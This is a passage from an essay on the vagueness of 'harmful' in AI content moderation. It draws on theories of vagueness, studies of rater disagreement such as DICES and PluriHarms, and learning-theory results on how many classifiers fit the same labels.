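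### The edges of the borderline region

The range from 16 to 22 hours was only an assumption, and higher-order vagueness makes it hard to believe. The range implies that the reply is definitely harmless at 15 hours and 59 minutes and borderline one minute later. A degree theory has the same problem, because it implies that there is a last minute at which "the reply is harmless" is completely true.

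Fine responds by treating "admissible" as vague too. The admissible cut-offs might run from 16 hours to 22, or from 16 hours and 10 minutes to 21 hours and 50 minutes. Each range is a set of precisifications, so we need a set of such sets. If it is vague which ranges belong to that set, we need a set of sets of sets, and so on. A sentence is then true if it is true on every admissible way of making all these choices. Fine sees no natural point at which to stop. He considers counting anything at all close to being borderline as clearly borderline, which would give truth a sharp boundary. The only alternative he sees is that the set of admissible precisifications is intrinsically vague, in which case what our language means is a vague fact.

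Sainsbury thought that a word with an exact borderline region is not vague, and his example was the invented predicate "child\*". In *Vagueness as Indeterminacy*, Weatherson defends the traditional view that having borderline cases is enough to make a word vague, and argues that vagueness doesn't require a convincing sorites argument. An academic with one child has few children for an academic, and one with five does not. It is unclear where the change comes, but nobody feels forced to agree that if one child is few, two must be. Similarly, if the driver's form allowed only the answers 1, 19 and 24 hours, the sorites argument would no longer be convincing, but 19 hours would still be a borderline case.

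If Weatherson is right, a moderation system with a third label for borderline replies could define a vague predicate, even though the label would apply between two exact scores. That predicate might still not be "harmful", whose borderline region has no edges that anyone can identify.

### Single verdicts and complete lists

Fine later became dissatisfied with supervaluationism. In his 2020 book *Vagueness: A Global Approach*, he argues that indeterminacy belongs to a range of cases and never to a single case. Someone who goes through the driver's series one message at a time has to suspend judgement somewhere, but she doesn't have to do so at any particular message. On this view, any one of the classifier's 1,381 verdicts might be acceptable by itself, including the one at 19 hours, but the complete list is unacceptable because it leaves no case open.

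Holliday (2024), in *Vagueness and the Connectives*, explains how much logic has to change to allow such views. The claims behind the No Sharp Boundaries paradox accept the clear cases at both ends of the series but deny any sharp change in between. These claims are inconsistent in classical logic and even in intuitionistic logic, a weaker system that some philosophers have adopted because of the sorites paradox. Fine makes them consistent by giving up the law of excluded middle, which says that every statement of the form "P or not P" is true.

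Orthologic, which originated in the study of quantum mechanics, also makes them consistent but keeps excluded middle. For each of the 1,381 messages, we can accept that the reply is harmful or not harmful, and we can accept all of these statements together. Classical logic lets us infer from these statements that one of the 2¹³⁸¹ complete lists of verdicts is correct, but orthologic does not. A classifier produces one of these lists, so if orthologic is the right logic for "harmful", we can't assume that there is a correct list for it to match. Holliday considers orthologic mainly because of words such as "might" and "must", so it has a motivation independent of the sorites paradox.

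The drawback of Fine's newer logic is clearest in everyday reasoning. Suppose we know that Janet and John won't both be at a party, and that Janet will be there. Williamson points out that we can't conclude in Fine's logic that John won't be. The company with classifiers for "harmful" and "safe" would have the same problem. It could still say that no reply is both, so it would know something was wrong when both classifiers output yes at 19 hours and 30 minutes. But even if it established that the reply was harmful, it could not conclude by logic alone that the reply was not safe.

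## What labels on borderline cases record

Half of the raters call the reply at 19 hours harmful, and theories of vagueness explain this split differently. But a split among raters doesn't prove that a case is borderline. The raters might understand "harmful" differently or picture different journeys, and a few might not be paying attention. A classifier trained on their labels learns the split, whatever caused it.

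### Five causes of a split

*The 'Problem' of Human Label Variation* (2022) attributes variation in labels to ambiguous items, uncertain raters, genuine disagreement and questions with several correct answers. In the driver's case, it is useful to separate five causes because each requires a different test.

| Cause | What happens at 19 hours | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Different senses | Some raters count only physical injury, others count distress too. | Specify the sense. |
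| Missing context | Some picture a five-minute drive, others three hours of motorway. | State the distance and the other facts. |
| Carelessness | Some raters misread the number or click at random. | Ask again, and include clear cases. |
| Different values | Raters agree on the risk of a crash but not on how much risk is acceptable. | Give everyone the same risk, and check whether the strict raters are strict about other dangers. |
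| Vagueness | The word leaves the case open. | Remove the other four causes and see whether a split remains. |

*Human-Model Divergence in the Handling of Vagueness* (Stengel-Eskin, Guallar-Blasco and Van Durme, 2021) relies on a similar contrast. More context or a sharper photograph can resolve an ambiguous or underspecified question, but "heap" stays vague even for someone who knows the exact number of grains.

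Adding context can also move a borderline region instead of removing it. Suppose half of the raters picture the short drive and would split evenly at 21 hours, while the other half picture the motorway and would split evenly at 17. Together they split evenly at 19. If the company now states that the drive takes five minutes, most raters will call the reply at 19 hours harmless, but they will split evenly at 21. To find out how much of the disagreement came from missing context, engineers therefore have to repeat the whole series and check whether the range of disputed cases has narrowed.

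Different values are the hardest cause of disagreement to separate from vagueness. Two raters who know every fact may give firm and opposite verdicts at 19 hours, either because one tolerates less risk or because they have drawn different lines that the word permits. We could ask each whether the other has made a mistake. If both say no, that suggests vagueness, and if both say yes, that suggests a clash of values. But "harmful" is partly evaluative, so the word may leave open how much weight to give a risk. In that case the two causes overlap, and no test will separate them completely.

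The reasons raters write for their labels can reveal differences in sense. Two studies analysed these reasons in natural language inference, a task in which raters decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. *Ecologically Valid Explanations for Label Variation in NLI* (2023) found that raters often gave different labels because they were answering different questions about the same text. In *Agree, Disagree, Explain* (2025), two raters whose reasons fell into the same category were highly likely to choose the same label. We would expect this if differences in reasoning produced the different labels, though people may also choose a label first and then find a reason to fit it.

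Raters can also give the same label for different reasons. In about 13% of the cases in *Ecologically Valid Explanations for Label Variation in NLI*, raters understood the text differently but gave the same label. Similarly, two people might both call the reply to the driver harmful, one because she may crash and the other because it dismisses her worry. Their matching labels would not show that they had the same property in mind.

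### Asking the same rater twice

In *Typicality, Graded Membership, and Vagueness*, the psychologist Hampton (2007) considers what it would mean if 60% of people said that chess is a sport. Perhaps 60% firmly believe that it is and the rest firmly believe that it isn't, or perhaps everyone is unsure and says yes with a probability of 0.6. Both explanations predict the same percentage, so we can't tell from a single round of answers which is right.

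A second round of labeling by the same raters can help distinguish firm disagreement from indecision when 50% of raters say "harmful" in either case. If all 100 raters have firm opinions about the reply at 19 hours, none of them will change their verdict. If all of them choose at random with even odds, about 50 will change. If half of them say "harmful" nine times out of ten and the other half one time out of ten, about 18 will change.

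McCloskey and Glucksberg (1978), in *Natural categories*, ran this kind of test with everyday categories such as vegetables and vehicles. For each item they recorded how typical it was, what proportion of people disagreed with the most common answer, and how often people contradicted their own earlier answer. According to Hampton, they repeated the questions after a few weeks, and people changed their verdicts more often on items of borderline typicality. But people contradicted themselves less often than they disagreed with one another. Hampton concludes that people have somewhat steady individual opinions about borderline cases but also waver, so neither simple explanation of the chess figure is right.

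Raters can change their verdicts for reasons other than vagueness. *Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity* (2020) repeats the methodologist Klaus Krippendorff's warning that retesting can itself make raters careless, distracted or less strict as they tire. Clear cases provide a rough way to tell these causes from vagueness. Someone who clicks at random will sometimes contradict herself about a driver who has been awake for one hour, whereas wavering due to vagueness should occur mostly in the middle of the series.

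Retesting can also bring raters closer together. For *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), two annotators scored 250 texts for subjectivity a second time. In the first round, the correlations between annotators had been weak, none stronger than 0.24. In the second, the two annotators' scores had a correlation of 0.678, so they agreed with each other more closely than either agreed with their own earlier scores. Their scores also changed most on the texts where they had differed most. One explanation is that they had come to understand the task in the same way, in which case their early disagreement did not reflect settled opinions. Chance probably contributed too, because two scores that happen to be far apart tend to be closer when measured again.

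### Hampton's threshold model

Hampton found in earlier work that membership in everyday categories falls off gradually, with no obvious break. The textbook chapter *5.2 Nature of Categories* gives some of his examples: people only just counted sinks as kitchen utensils and only just excluded sponges.

He explains this with his threshold model, in which a person compares an item with her idea of the category and says yes if the match is close enough. The idea of the item, the idea of the category and the closeness required can each vary between people, occasions and contexts. If the required closeness follows a bell curve, the proportion of people who say yes should rise along an S-shaped curve as the match gets closer.

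In *Similarity-based categorization and fuzziness of natural categories*, Hampton tested this prediction on 482 items in 17 categories from McCloskey and Glucksberg's data, using typicality ratings to measure match. The curve fitted well as a first approximation, but he also found systematic departures from it. He traced some of these to unfamiliar items and to items that people merely associated with a category.

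In the driver example, the model gives each rater a personal cut-off, and the rater share at *n* hours is the share of raters whose cut-off is at *n* or earlier. On this interpretation, 12 of the 100 raters have cut-offs at or before 16 hours, another 22 between 16 and 18, and 16 more between 18 and 19. A "harmful" label at 19 hours is evidence that the rater's cut-off, on that day and in that context, was no later than 19 hours. The classifier's cut-off, 19 hours, is the median of the raters' cut-offs. An epistemicist can accept all of this and still deny that harm begins at the median.

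People seem to draw their lines consistently. Hampton reports a study in which participants judged pairs of colours between blue and purple and broke the natural order of the colours only eight times in nearly 6,000 trials. He proposes a psychological version of supervaluationism in which each act of judging serves as one precisification. On any one occasion, a rater who applies a single cut-off will not call the same reply both harmful and not harmful, even if her cut-off is different next week.

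This doesn't explain why some cases seem borderline to one person at a single moment. In a 2004 study, Hampton let people answer "clearly", "intermediate" or "clearly not", and asked those who chose "intermediate" why. They cited ignorance, ambiguity, and uncertainty over whether the category was meant in a broad or narrow sense about equally often. So even an explicit "borderline" label can record several things.

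Hampton proposes that people judge partly by how they expect others to use a word, and that a case seems vague when they expect no strong consensus. If so, a rater's label may partly be a guess about how other raters would label the case. He concludes that there is no correct usage beyond the one that emerges from everybody's guesses. The evidence doesn't establish this, since people could also rely on one another's opinions when a question has a correct answer that none of them knows.

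Bonini and colleagues (1999) found a gap between the greatest height that people considered not tall and the least height that they considered tall. They found a similar gap for "above average height", which has an exact boundary that most people don't know. So if raters avoid both "harmful" and "harmless" between 18 and 20 hours, we can't tell from their answers alone whether the boundary doesn't exist or is just unknown.

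### Datasets with many raters

Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) say in *DICES Dataset* that most annotation tasks use only three to five raters per conversation. They recruited 123 people in the United States to judge the safety of the same 350 chatbot conversations. They later removed 19 of them for reasons such as working suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label, which left 104 judgements per conversation. Just over 60% of these judgements were "safe", 33% "unsafe" and 6% "unsure". A second set of 990 conversations had 60 to 70 raters each.

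Safety experts also labelled the 350 conversations, and their labels differed from the majority's in 34% of them. The expert chose "unsafe" and the majority "safe" in 30%, and the reverse happened in 4%. The experts also define the raters' guidelines, so they may have applied the company's sense of "unsafe" and the crowd an ordinary one. Aroyo and colleagues admit they can't yet fully separate sincere disagreement from noise caused by rater error, poor task design or low-quality items.

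For *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) deliberately collected borderline cases. They used a language model to write 11 versions of each of 5,692 requests to an AI assistant, ranging from benign to clearly harmful, and selected 150, mostly from the middle of the range. Each of 100 Americans then rated all 150 for harmfulness from 0 to 100. Carelessness probably explains little of their disagreement. Li and colleagues had already excluded eight people who failed attention checks, and the rest gave average ratings of about 92 to three plainly harmful requests and 7 to three plainly benign ones.

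The ratings varied most for requests in the middle and upper-middle of the range. Features of the request, such as whether it concerned self-harm or harm to children, explained about 27% of the variance in ratings. Raters' traits explained about 2%, or 7% when the model allowed for combinations of traits. A model with traits, features and their interactions explained about 30%. People with more experience of online abuse tended to give higher ratings, while men, liberals and more educated people tended to give lower ones.

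Li and colleagues conclude that disagreement about harm is systematic and not simply noise. Their results support this for part of the disagreement, but most of the variance is still unexplained. Since each person rated each request only once, the data can't show how much of the rest comes from stable personal opinions and how much from people who might rate the same request differently another time.

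Smaller projects usually summarise agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. *Something Just Like TRuST* (2025) reports an alpha of 0.56 for toxicity after raters had three rounds of training, and cites values of 0.46, 0.51 and 0.64 for earlier datasets. *Modeling subjectivity (by Mimicking Annotator Annotation) in toxic comment identification* (2023) cites a value of 0.38 for researchers who already knew the definition of hate speech. Raters still seem to disagree after being trained or given a definition.

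These values are hard to compare because alpha depends on how many clear cases a dataset contains. For the six replies in the driver's table, alpha is about 0.35. If we add six replies that all 100 raters call harmless and six that they all call harmful, alpha rises to about 0.79, although no rater has changed a verdict on the original six. A difference in alpha between two datasets may therefore mean that the researchers chose harder cases for one than for the other.

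### "Sunny", "young" and the slider

Stengel-Eskin and colleagues studied models that learn vague words from yes-or-no answers. They took questions such as "Is it sunny?" from two collections of questions about photographs (VQA and GQA) and focused on six words: "sunny", "cloudy", "young", "old", "new" and "adult". VQA already had ten answers to each question, and they counted a photograph as borderline if even one answer differed from the rest. For GQA, they asked ten people to answer on a slider from "no" (0) to "yes" (100), and counted a photograph as borderline if the average answer was between 15 and 85. By these rules, nearly half of the photographs in each collection were borderline.

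The tested model, LXMERT, was almost perfect on clear cases. On the VQA questions about "sunny", its accuracy was 99.67% for photographs that were clear cases and 69.78% for borderline ones. The drop was generally smaller on GQA, and there was none for "old". Some drop is unsurprising, because the recorded answer to a borderline question is open to dispute.

More tellingly, when the researchers put the photographs in order, people's average slider positions rose gradually along an S-shaped curve, while the model's scores stayed close to 0 or 1. Such a curve fitted the model's scores about as badly as it fitted random numbers. LXMERT could also have answered "partly cloudy" or "overcast", but it gave more than 98% of its probability to "yes" and "no". Language models showed a similar pattern when they judged whether definitions of words were true.

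Stengel-Eskin and colleagues blame two assumptions behind such datasets. The first is that a fixed mapping from inputs to labels exists, so every photograph either belongs to the extension of "cloudy" or doesn't. The second is that raters can reliably recover this mapping. They think the first fails for borderline cases, but the second may hold if raters can use a slider, because people's slider positions were fairly close together even in the middle of the scale.

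Their method makes both findings a little less certain. They excluded raters who agreed with the majority less than 75% of the time, which would have made the remaining raters' positions look closer together. Carelessness can also produce borderline cases if one dissenting answer in ten is enough to make a photograph borderline. If each of ten raters mislabels 2% of clear photographs, about 18% of those photographs will get at least one wrong answer.

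LXMERT dates from 2019, and current models may behave differently. But *PluriHarms* includes a related comparison with WildGuard, a model trained to detect unsafe requests. On a scale from 0 to 1, its yes-or-no verdicts differed from people's ratings by 0.403 on average, slightly worse than random guesses at 0.386. Its probabilities differed by 0.364. Part of this gap arises because a yes counts as 1, which is 0.4 away from a rating of 0.6. GPT-4.1, a general-purpose model, differed by 0.263 when given no examples.

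### Forced choices, majority votes and soft labels

A yes-or-no question can create disagreement where there was none. Suppose all 100 raters would put the reply at 19 hours exactly in the middle of a slider. They agree completely about the case, but they may well split 50 to 50 if they have to choose between "harmful" and "not harmful". A forced choice also records the same label from a rater who is certain and from one who nearly chose the other answer.

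A majority vote then discards the information about how raters split. The reply at 20 hours, which 66% of raters call harmful, gets the same label as the reply at 24 hours, which 97% call harmful. With few raters, the vote is also unreliable. If five raters drawn from a large pool judge the reply at 18 hours, which 34% of the pool would call harmful, the majority will call it harmful about 22% of the time. Some of the sharp labels in a typical dataset therefore depend on which raters happened to judge the case.

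Engineers can instead train on soft labels, which record the proportion of raters who gave each answer. A classifier trained this way gets its lowest loss by matching the rater share, as in the driver's example. A classifier trained only on the majority's answer gets a lower loss the more steeply its score rises. If we set aside the tie at 19 hours and make the curve ten times steeper, the score at 18 hours falls from 34% to 0.1%, the score at 20 hours rises from 66% to 99.9%, and the loss on the majority labels goes down.

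With a threshold of 0.5, both curves put the cut-off at 19 hours. If the company becomes more cautious and lowers the threshold to 0.3, the cut-off moves to 17 hours and 44 minutes on the gradual curve, but only to 18 hours and 52 minutes on the steep one. The steep curve no longer shows that a third of raters already object at 18 hours.

Soft labels still don't record who gave each answer. Li and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 one person's ratings of 100 requests and had it predict that person's ratings of the other 50. Its predictions were off by 0.196 on average, compared with 0.254 when they gave it everyone's average ratings instead. So a model can learn differences between individuals that averages leave out, though some of the improvement may come from learning how a person uses the scale rather than what they think about harm.

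Proportions also don't show whether each rater was consistent. In the driver's survey, 34 raters call the reply harmful at 18 hours, and 34 call it not harmful at 20. These could be different people, each drawing a sensible line somewhere. They could also be the same 34 people, each thinking that two more hours awake makes the reply harmless. The soft labels would be the same in both cases, and only the individual answers would show that a third of the raters had misread the task.

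## Whether training data single out one boundary

The driver's survey has labels from only 100 people on six messages. A defender of a unique boundary could fairly object that the sample is too small, and that enough labels would settle where "harmful" begins. So suppose the engineers know, for each of the 1,381 messages, exactly what share of a very large pool of raters would call the reply harmful.

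### The best classifier with unlimited labels

Suppose the classifier makes one error each time it disagrees with a rater, whether it outputs yes or no, and *p*(*x*) is the share of raters who chose "harmful" for message *x*. A yes disagrees with everyone who chose "not harmful", so its error rate on that message is 1 − *p*(*x*). The error rate of a no is *p*(*x*). A yes is therefore at least as good as a no when *p*(*x*) ≥ 1/2.

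The total error is the average of these rates over all messages, weighted by how often each one occurs. The verdict on one message doesn't affect the error on any other, so a classifier that gives each message the verdict with the lower error rate has the lowest possible total. Statisticians call this the Bayes classifier, and it outputs yes if and only if at least half of the raters would. In the driver's series, it changes its verdict at 19 hours. At 18 hours it disagrees with 34% of raters, but the opposite verdict would disagree with 66%.

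A rival that gives a different verdict on *x* raises the error rate there by |2*p*(*x*) − 1|, which is zero only if the raters split exactly in half. Two classifiers with the lowest total error can therefore differ only on ties or on messages that nobody sends. The driver's series has one tie, at exactly 19 hours, so the first yes can come at 19 hours or a minute later. Every other verdict is fixed, regardless of the shape of the curve or the kind of program the engineers use.

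This is the strongest argument in learning theory for a unique boundary, but its exception for messages that nobody sends is a serious problem. If no driver ever reports 30 hours awake, a classifier that outputs "no" at 30 hours can still have the lowest possible error, even though the reply would clearly be harmful. "Harmful" also applies to possible replies, which error rates don't measure.

The best classifier's error rate is also only slightly lower than those of classifiers with nearby cut-offs. If all 1,381 messages are equally common, its error rate is about 8.8%, compared with about 9.5% for a classifier with its cut-off at 20 hours. Moving the first yes from 19 hours and one minute to 19 hours and two minutes adds about four errors per million labels.

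Real classifiers may not come close to this ideal. *Two Uncertainties Are Not One* (2026) tested a cheap moderation model on comments that raters often disagreed about. The model's confidence barely tracked the disagreement, and it was sometimes confident about sarcastic or coded comments that split the raters. A score of 0.5 from such a classifier would therefore be poor evidence that half the raters object. Splitting the question into many smaller ones and measuring how much the answers conflicted tracked the disagreement better.

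### What the best boundary depends on

The derivation used a particular pool of raters and a particular way of counting errors. If we change either, the best cut-off moves.

| Raters | Rule for a yes | Best cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| Original pool | at least half | 19 hours |
| Original pool | at least two-thirds | about 20 hours 2 minutes |
| Three-quarters original, one-quarter more lenient | at least half | about 19 hours 28 minutes |
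| Half original, half more lenient | at least half | 20 hours |

For the two-thirds rule, setting the curve 1/(1 + e^(−(*n* − 19)/1.5)) equal to 2/3 gives *n* = 19 + 1.5 ln 2, or about 20.04 hours. The more lenient raters' curve has the same shape but is centred on 21 hours instead of 19. At 20 hours, 66% of the original pool and 34% of the lenient pool call the reply harmful, so an equal mixture of the two pools splits evenly.

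A change in who uses the service can move the cut-off even if no rater changes her mind. Suppose that raters know whether each driver faces the five-minute drive or the long motorway journey, but the classifier's only input is hours awake. If the two kinds of driver are equally common, the best cut-off is 19 hours, midway between the raters' cut-offs of 21 hours for the short drive and 17 for the long one. If four in five drivers have the short drive, the best cut-off is about 20 hours and 23 minutes.

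Datasets for safety classifiers differ in the same way. The classifier Qwen3Guard can label a text "Controversial" as well as safe or unsafe. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) found that treating controversial texts as unsafe matches the labels in Aegis, a benchmark with a stricter policy, more closely. It also found that safety policies were inconsistent across datasets and other developers' classifiers. Even with unlimited labels, data that followed Aegis's policy would fix a different boundary from data that followed a more relaxed one.

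Even if the privileged pool were all competent speakers of English, its membership would be imprecise, because "competent speaker" is itself vague. It is unclear how many odd verdicts someone can give and still count as competent. Admitting only people who get the clear cases right would require knowing which cases are clear.

A better argument for the majority rule is that only a threshold of one half treats "harmful" and "not harmful" alike, whereas a two-thirds rule, for example, favours one of them. This is a good reason to use one half when both errors are equally bad, but not when one is worse. The argument also concerns only fairness between the two answers, and doesn't show that a reply becomes harmful when the 51st person in a hundred objects.

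### How many labels it takes to find a minute

Suppose the company has settled on the original pool and the majority rule, and only needs to find the cut-off. With 100 randomly chosen raters and a true share of one half, the observed share will typically differ from the true one by about √(0.5 × 0.5/100), or 5 percentage points (the standard error). At 19 hours the curve rises by one sixth per hour, so a 5-point error in the share shifts the cut-off by 0.05 ÷ (1/6) = 0.3 hours, or 18 minutes.

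To get a standard error of one minute, the company must measure the share with a standard error of 1/360, which takes 0.25 × 360², or 32,400, raters. The estimate would still be more than a minute off about a third of the time. The number of raters grows with the square of the precision, so a standard error of one second would take about 117 million.

Labels on other cases help locate the cut-off if we know the shape of the curve. With a different hundred raters for each of the six messages in the driver's table, the fitted curve would locate the cut-off with a standard error of about nine minutes. But these labels help only because we assume the curve is smooth and symmetrical. If the real curve had a bump between 18 and 20 hours, the estimate could be well off, and more labels at 16 and 24 hours would not reveal the bump.

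The majority's cut-off is still real. At ten seconds each, 32,400 labels would take 90 hours, which a company could afford. But those labels would locate the boundary for only one driver, car, road and distance. Covering ten distances and ten kinds of road would take 100 such series, or 3.24 million labels, and some raters would change their minds before they finished.

### Why many classifiers fit the same labels

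Engineers never have labels for every input, so they rely on a classifier to extend the labels to new cases. The version space is the set of all classifiers of a given kind that fit every existing label. Leaving out the tie, the majority labels in the driver's table are no at 16 and 18 hours and yes at 20, 22 and 24. A classifier with a single cut-off fits these labels if its first yes comes at any minute from 18 hours and one minute to 20 hours, so the version space for classifiers of this kind has 120 members.

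We found only 120 classifiers that fit the five labels because we assumed a single cut-off. Without that assumption, each of the 1,376 unlabelled messages can get either verdict, so 2¹³⁷⁶ classifiers fit. The engineers would then have to label every message to isolate one classifier, whereas with a single cut-off seven more labels would be enough, because each can halve the set of remaining classifiers.

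No-free-lunch theorems show that labels support a prediction about a new case only if we also assume something about how the cases are related. Suppose three messages remain unlabelled. There are eight ways to label them, and any given message is harmful in four of the eight, so a classifier's output for that message is right in exactly four. Averaged over all eight, every classifier gets one and a half of the three messages right, including one that copies the label of the nearest labelled message and one that always gives the opposite label. The same counting works for any number of messages.

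The theorem gives equal weight to absurd possibilities, such as a reply that is harmful at 20 hours, harmless at 21 and harmful again at 22. If we require verdicts to respect the order of the series, only 1,382 of the 2¹³⁸¹ complete lists remain. The meaning of "harmful" therefore excludes nearly all the lists, but it doesn't determine which of the 120 single cut-offs is correct, because they all respect the order.

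In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) describe the practical version of this problem. They call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many classifiers that do about equally well on examples held back from training. One of their examples is a standard epidemic model, in which each infected person at first infects *β* others a day and stays infectious for *D* days, so early infections grow at the rate *β* − 1/*D*. Early data determine only that difference, which is 0.2 both when *β* = 0.3 and *D* = 10 and when *β* = 0.4 and *D* = 5. Yet about 30% of the population is infected at the peak in the first case, and about 15% in the second. In the paper's own simulation, forecasts that fitted the early data identically differed by orders of magnitude at the peak.

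With noisy labels, no classifier fits every label, so researchers collect those that fit nearly as well as the best one. They call this collection a Rashomon set, after the film in which witnesses give incompatible accounts of one crime. In *Algorithmic Arbitrariness in Content Moderation*, Gomez, Machado and colleagues (2024) include every model whose error is less than 1 + *ε* times that of a reference model, with *ε* set to 0.016 in their main experiment. By that standard, any cut-off within about 26 minutes of 19 hours is as good as the best one, which leaves about fifty classifiers.

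Gomez and colleagues note that there is no standard way to choose *ε*. They based their value on a 95% confidence level, and a different level would have included more or fewer models. So someone had to choose a sharp boundary for the set of equally good classifiers, just as for the set of harmful replies.

### Kripke's "quus" and Goodman's "grue"

Philosophers knew long before these results that a finite set of examples fits many rules. Saul Kripke, interpreting Ludwig Wittgenstein, imagined a person who has never added a number as large as 57. Asked for 68 plus 57, she answers 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" she has always meant a different function, "quus". *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (2026) defines *x* quus *y* as *x* + *y* if both numbers are below 57, and as 5 otherwise. All her past answers fit both functions. The sceptic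 asks what fact about her makes 125 the right answer and 5 the wrong one.

*What Is It That You Don't Understand?* (2026) describes supervised learning as a clear case of ostensive teaching, in which we show the machine one object after another and name each. Suppose a classifier is trained on labeled replies to drivers, and every reply labeled "harmful" went to a driver who had been awake for at most 24 hours. Call a reply "quarmful" if it is harmful and the driver has been awake for at most 24 hours. The labels fit "quarmful" as well as "harmful", but a harmful reply to a driver who has been awake for 30 hours is not quarmful.

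Using simplicity to choose between boundaries that fit the same data requires a reason to prefer one starting vocabulary, as Nelson Goodman's "grue" shows. A thing is grue if it is green and first examined before a certain date, or if it is blue and not examined before then. All the emeralds examined so far are both green and grue, but if all emeralds are grue, those not examined before the date are blue. Goodman argued that the date in its definition doesn't make "grue" artificial, because which words need a date depends on the vocabulary we start with. "Bleen" is defined like "grue", with green and blue exchanged. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would need a date to define "green", as grue if examined before the date and otherwise bleen.

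*Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* concludes that a model based solely on finite past uses cannot capture what an expression means. This seems too strong an objection to machines in particular, because children also learn from finitely many examples. Unless people bring something to the examples that a classifier lacks, which would need a separate argument, Kripke's sceptical argument also shows that nobody means anything by "plus".

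*Data Evolution by Wittgenstein's Rule Following* (2026) summarises Kripke's reading, on which Wittgenstein's answer appeals to public practice, communal agreement and shared standards of correction. If a classifier trained on the driver's labels output "no" at 30 hours, any competent speaker would correct it, which makes "harmful" the right interpretation and "quarmful" the wrong one. The same answer works for "plus", because people who add have a procedure for checking any sum.

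Communal correction does not fix the exact cut-off. If one speaker draws the line at 19 hours and another at 19 hours and one minute, neither has grounds to correct the other, so the practice that rules out "quarmful" does not decide between them. An epistemicist would object that practice can fix more than people are able to correct, but then she can't use communal correction to explain how it does so.

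Unlimited labels wouldn't resolve the sceptic's problem either. They would show what raters are disposed to say in every case, but Kripke objected that people are disposed to make mistakes as well as to get things right. *Machines of Meaning* (2024) looks for the solution in the normativity of language, the idea that to mean something by a word is to be answerable to a standard for using it. The Bayes classifier predicts raters' labels as well as any classifier can, but its accuracy doesn't show whether those labels meet that standard.

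### Equally good classifiers and admissible ones

The set of classifiers that fit the labels about equally well may include some that are not admissible precisifications of "harmful" and may leave out some that are. Engineers therefore can't rely on training many classifiers and comparing their verdicts to find out how much freedom the word leaves.

Suppose the best classifier is changed to output "no" at exactly 19 hours and 30 minutes, with its other verdicts left the same. It then calls the reply harmless at that minute but harmful a minute earlier and a minute later. This breaks a penumbral connection, so the changed classifier is inadmissible, although its error is only about 0.012 percentage points higher than the best classifier's. An admissible classifier with its cut-off at 20 hours has an error 0.70 points higher than the best classifier's, an increase nearly 60 times as large.

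Average error also does little to rule out mistakes on clear cases. If a classifier is perfect except that it outputs yes for a driver who got up an hour ago, that mistake adds 0.07 percentage points of error, because it affects one message in 1,381. The margin that Gomez and colleagues used would allow about 0.14 points, so the classifier could get any single verdict in the series wrong and still count as equally good.

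Better tests can remove some of these classifiers. D'Amour and colleagues describe contrastive evaluations, which change an input in a controlled way and check how the output responds, including whether the results come in the right order. For the driver, engineers would change only the number of minutes and check all 1,380 pairs of neighbouring values. This would catch the classifier with the stray "no" at 19 hours and 30 minutes. But every classifier with a single cut-off would pass, so the test would leave a more admissible set of classifiers without singling one out.

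Several classifiers can together violate a penumbral connection even if each is the best possible and was trained on unlimited data. Suppose a company wants three labels for a reply: "harmful to the driver", "harmful to other people" and "harmful to both". One third of raters would apply all three, another third think the reply harms only the driver, and the rest think it harms only other people. Two-thirds of raters therefore apply each of the first two labels but only one third apply the third, so the best classifiers output yes, yes and no. These majority verdicts contradict each other even though each rater is consistent. Theorists of voting call this problem the discursive dilemma. It cannot arise in the driver's series as long as every rater has a single cut-off, because the share of raters who apply the label then never falls as the hours increase.

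### Classifiers that differ only by chance

Experiments can show how much equally good classifiers differ, and whether they differ only on cases where people would hesitate. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) separates how many near-optimal models there are, how much their predictions differ, and how much they rely on different features.

D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 image classifiers identically except for the random seed, which sets the starting parameters and other random parts of training. Each classified about 75.9% of the ImageNet test set correctly, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On average, two of the classifiers gave different answers for 16% of the pictures. On ObjectNet, which shows familiar objects in unusual settings, they differed on 51%. For a larger model with 86.2% accuracy, the disagreement rates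 were 6.4% and 25%.

Equally accurate classifiers can still disagree on many inputs. When two classifiers disagree, at least one is wrong, so two that are each wrong on 24.1% of inputs can disagree on up to 48.2%. These classifiers chose among many categories, so they could also disagree when both were wrong. Most of the categories have little to do with vagueness, and underspecification would occur even if every word had a sharp boundary that everyone knew.

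The same researchers found that classifiers can reach similar accuracy in different ways. They trained 100 language models to rate how similar two sentences are, and the models' ratings correlated with people's at between 0.87 and 0.90. But the correlation between how strongly a model associated professions with men or women and the actual share of women in each profession ranged from 0.3 to 0.7. If models trained in the same way can rely on such different cues, agreement between two models is weak evidence that they detect the same property.

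Gomez and colleagues trained a toxic-language classifier 40 times on the ToxiGen dataset, changing only the random seed, and kept the 35 versions that came close enough to a published reference model. They then ran these versions on four datasets. The versions were not unanimous on 34.2% of the test sentences, and two versions chosen at random disagreed on 8.3%. For a second model, for which they kept 16 of 20 versions, the corresponding figures were 23.9% and 6.9%.

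The 34.2% includes every sentence on which even one of the 35 versions differed from the rest, so it can only grow as researchers add models. The 8.3% is the average rate at which two versions disagreed across all sentences. On the sentences with any conflict, two random versions therefore disagreed about 24% of the time (8.3 divided by 34.2). If a fraction *q* of the versions is in the minority, two of them disagree with a probability of about 2*q*(1 − *q*), so *q* is about 14%. This means a typical disputed sentence split the versions roughly 30 to 5, and a company could get a fairly stable classification by majority vote.

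The sentences on which models disagree do not all seem to be borderline cases. Gomez and colleagues compared the models with human annotators on two datasets. Models disagreed with one another more on sentences that had divided the annotators, although they had never seen in training how the annotators split. But they also often disagreed on sentences about which the annotators were unanimous. Vagueness can explain at most the first finding. Conflict over a sentence that every annotator calls toxic looks like ordinary error. The models made many errors, and even the reference model classified 83% of ToxiGen sentences correctly but only 58% to 68% of those in the other three datasets.

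Gomez and colleagues compare the models to judges who toss a coin in a third of their cases. The comparison fits clear cases, where a coin toss can produce a wrong ruling. In a borderline case, either verdict may be consistent with the meaning of a vague word such as "harmful". Someone whose borderline post is removed can then still complain that the outcome depended only on a random seed, but not that the classifier misapplied the word.

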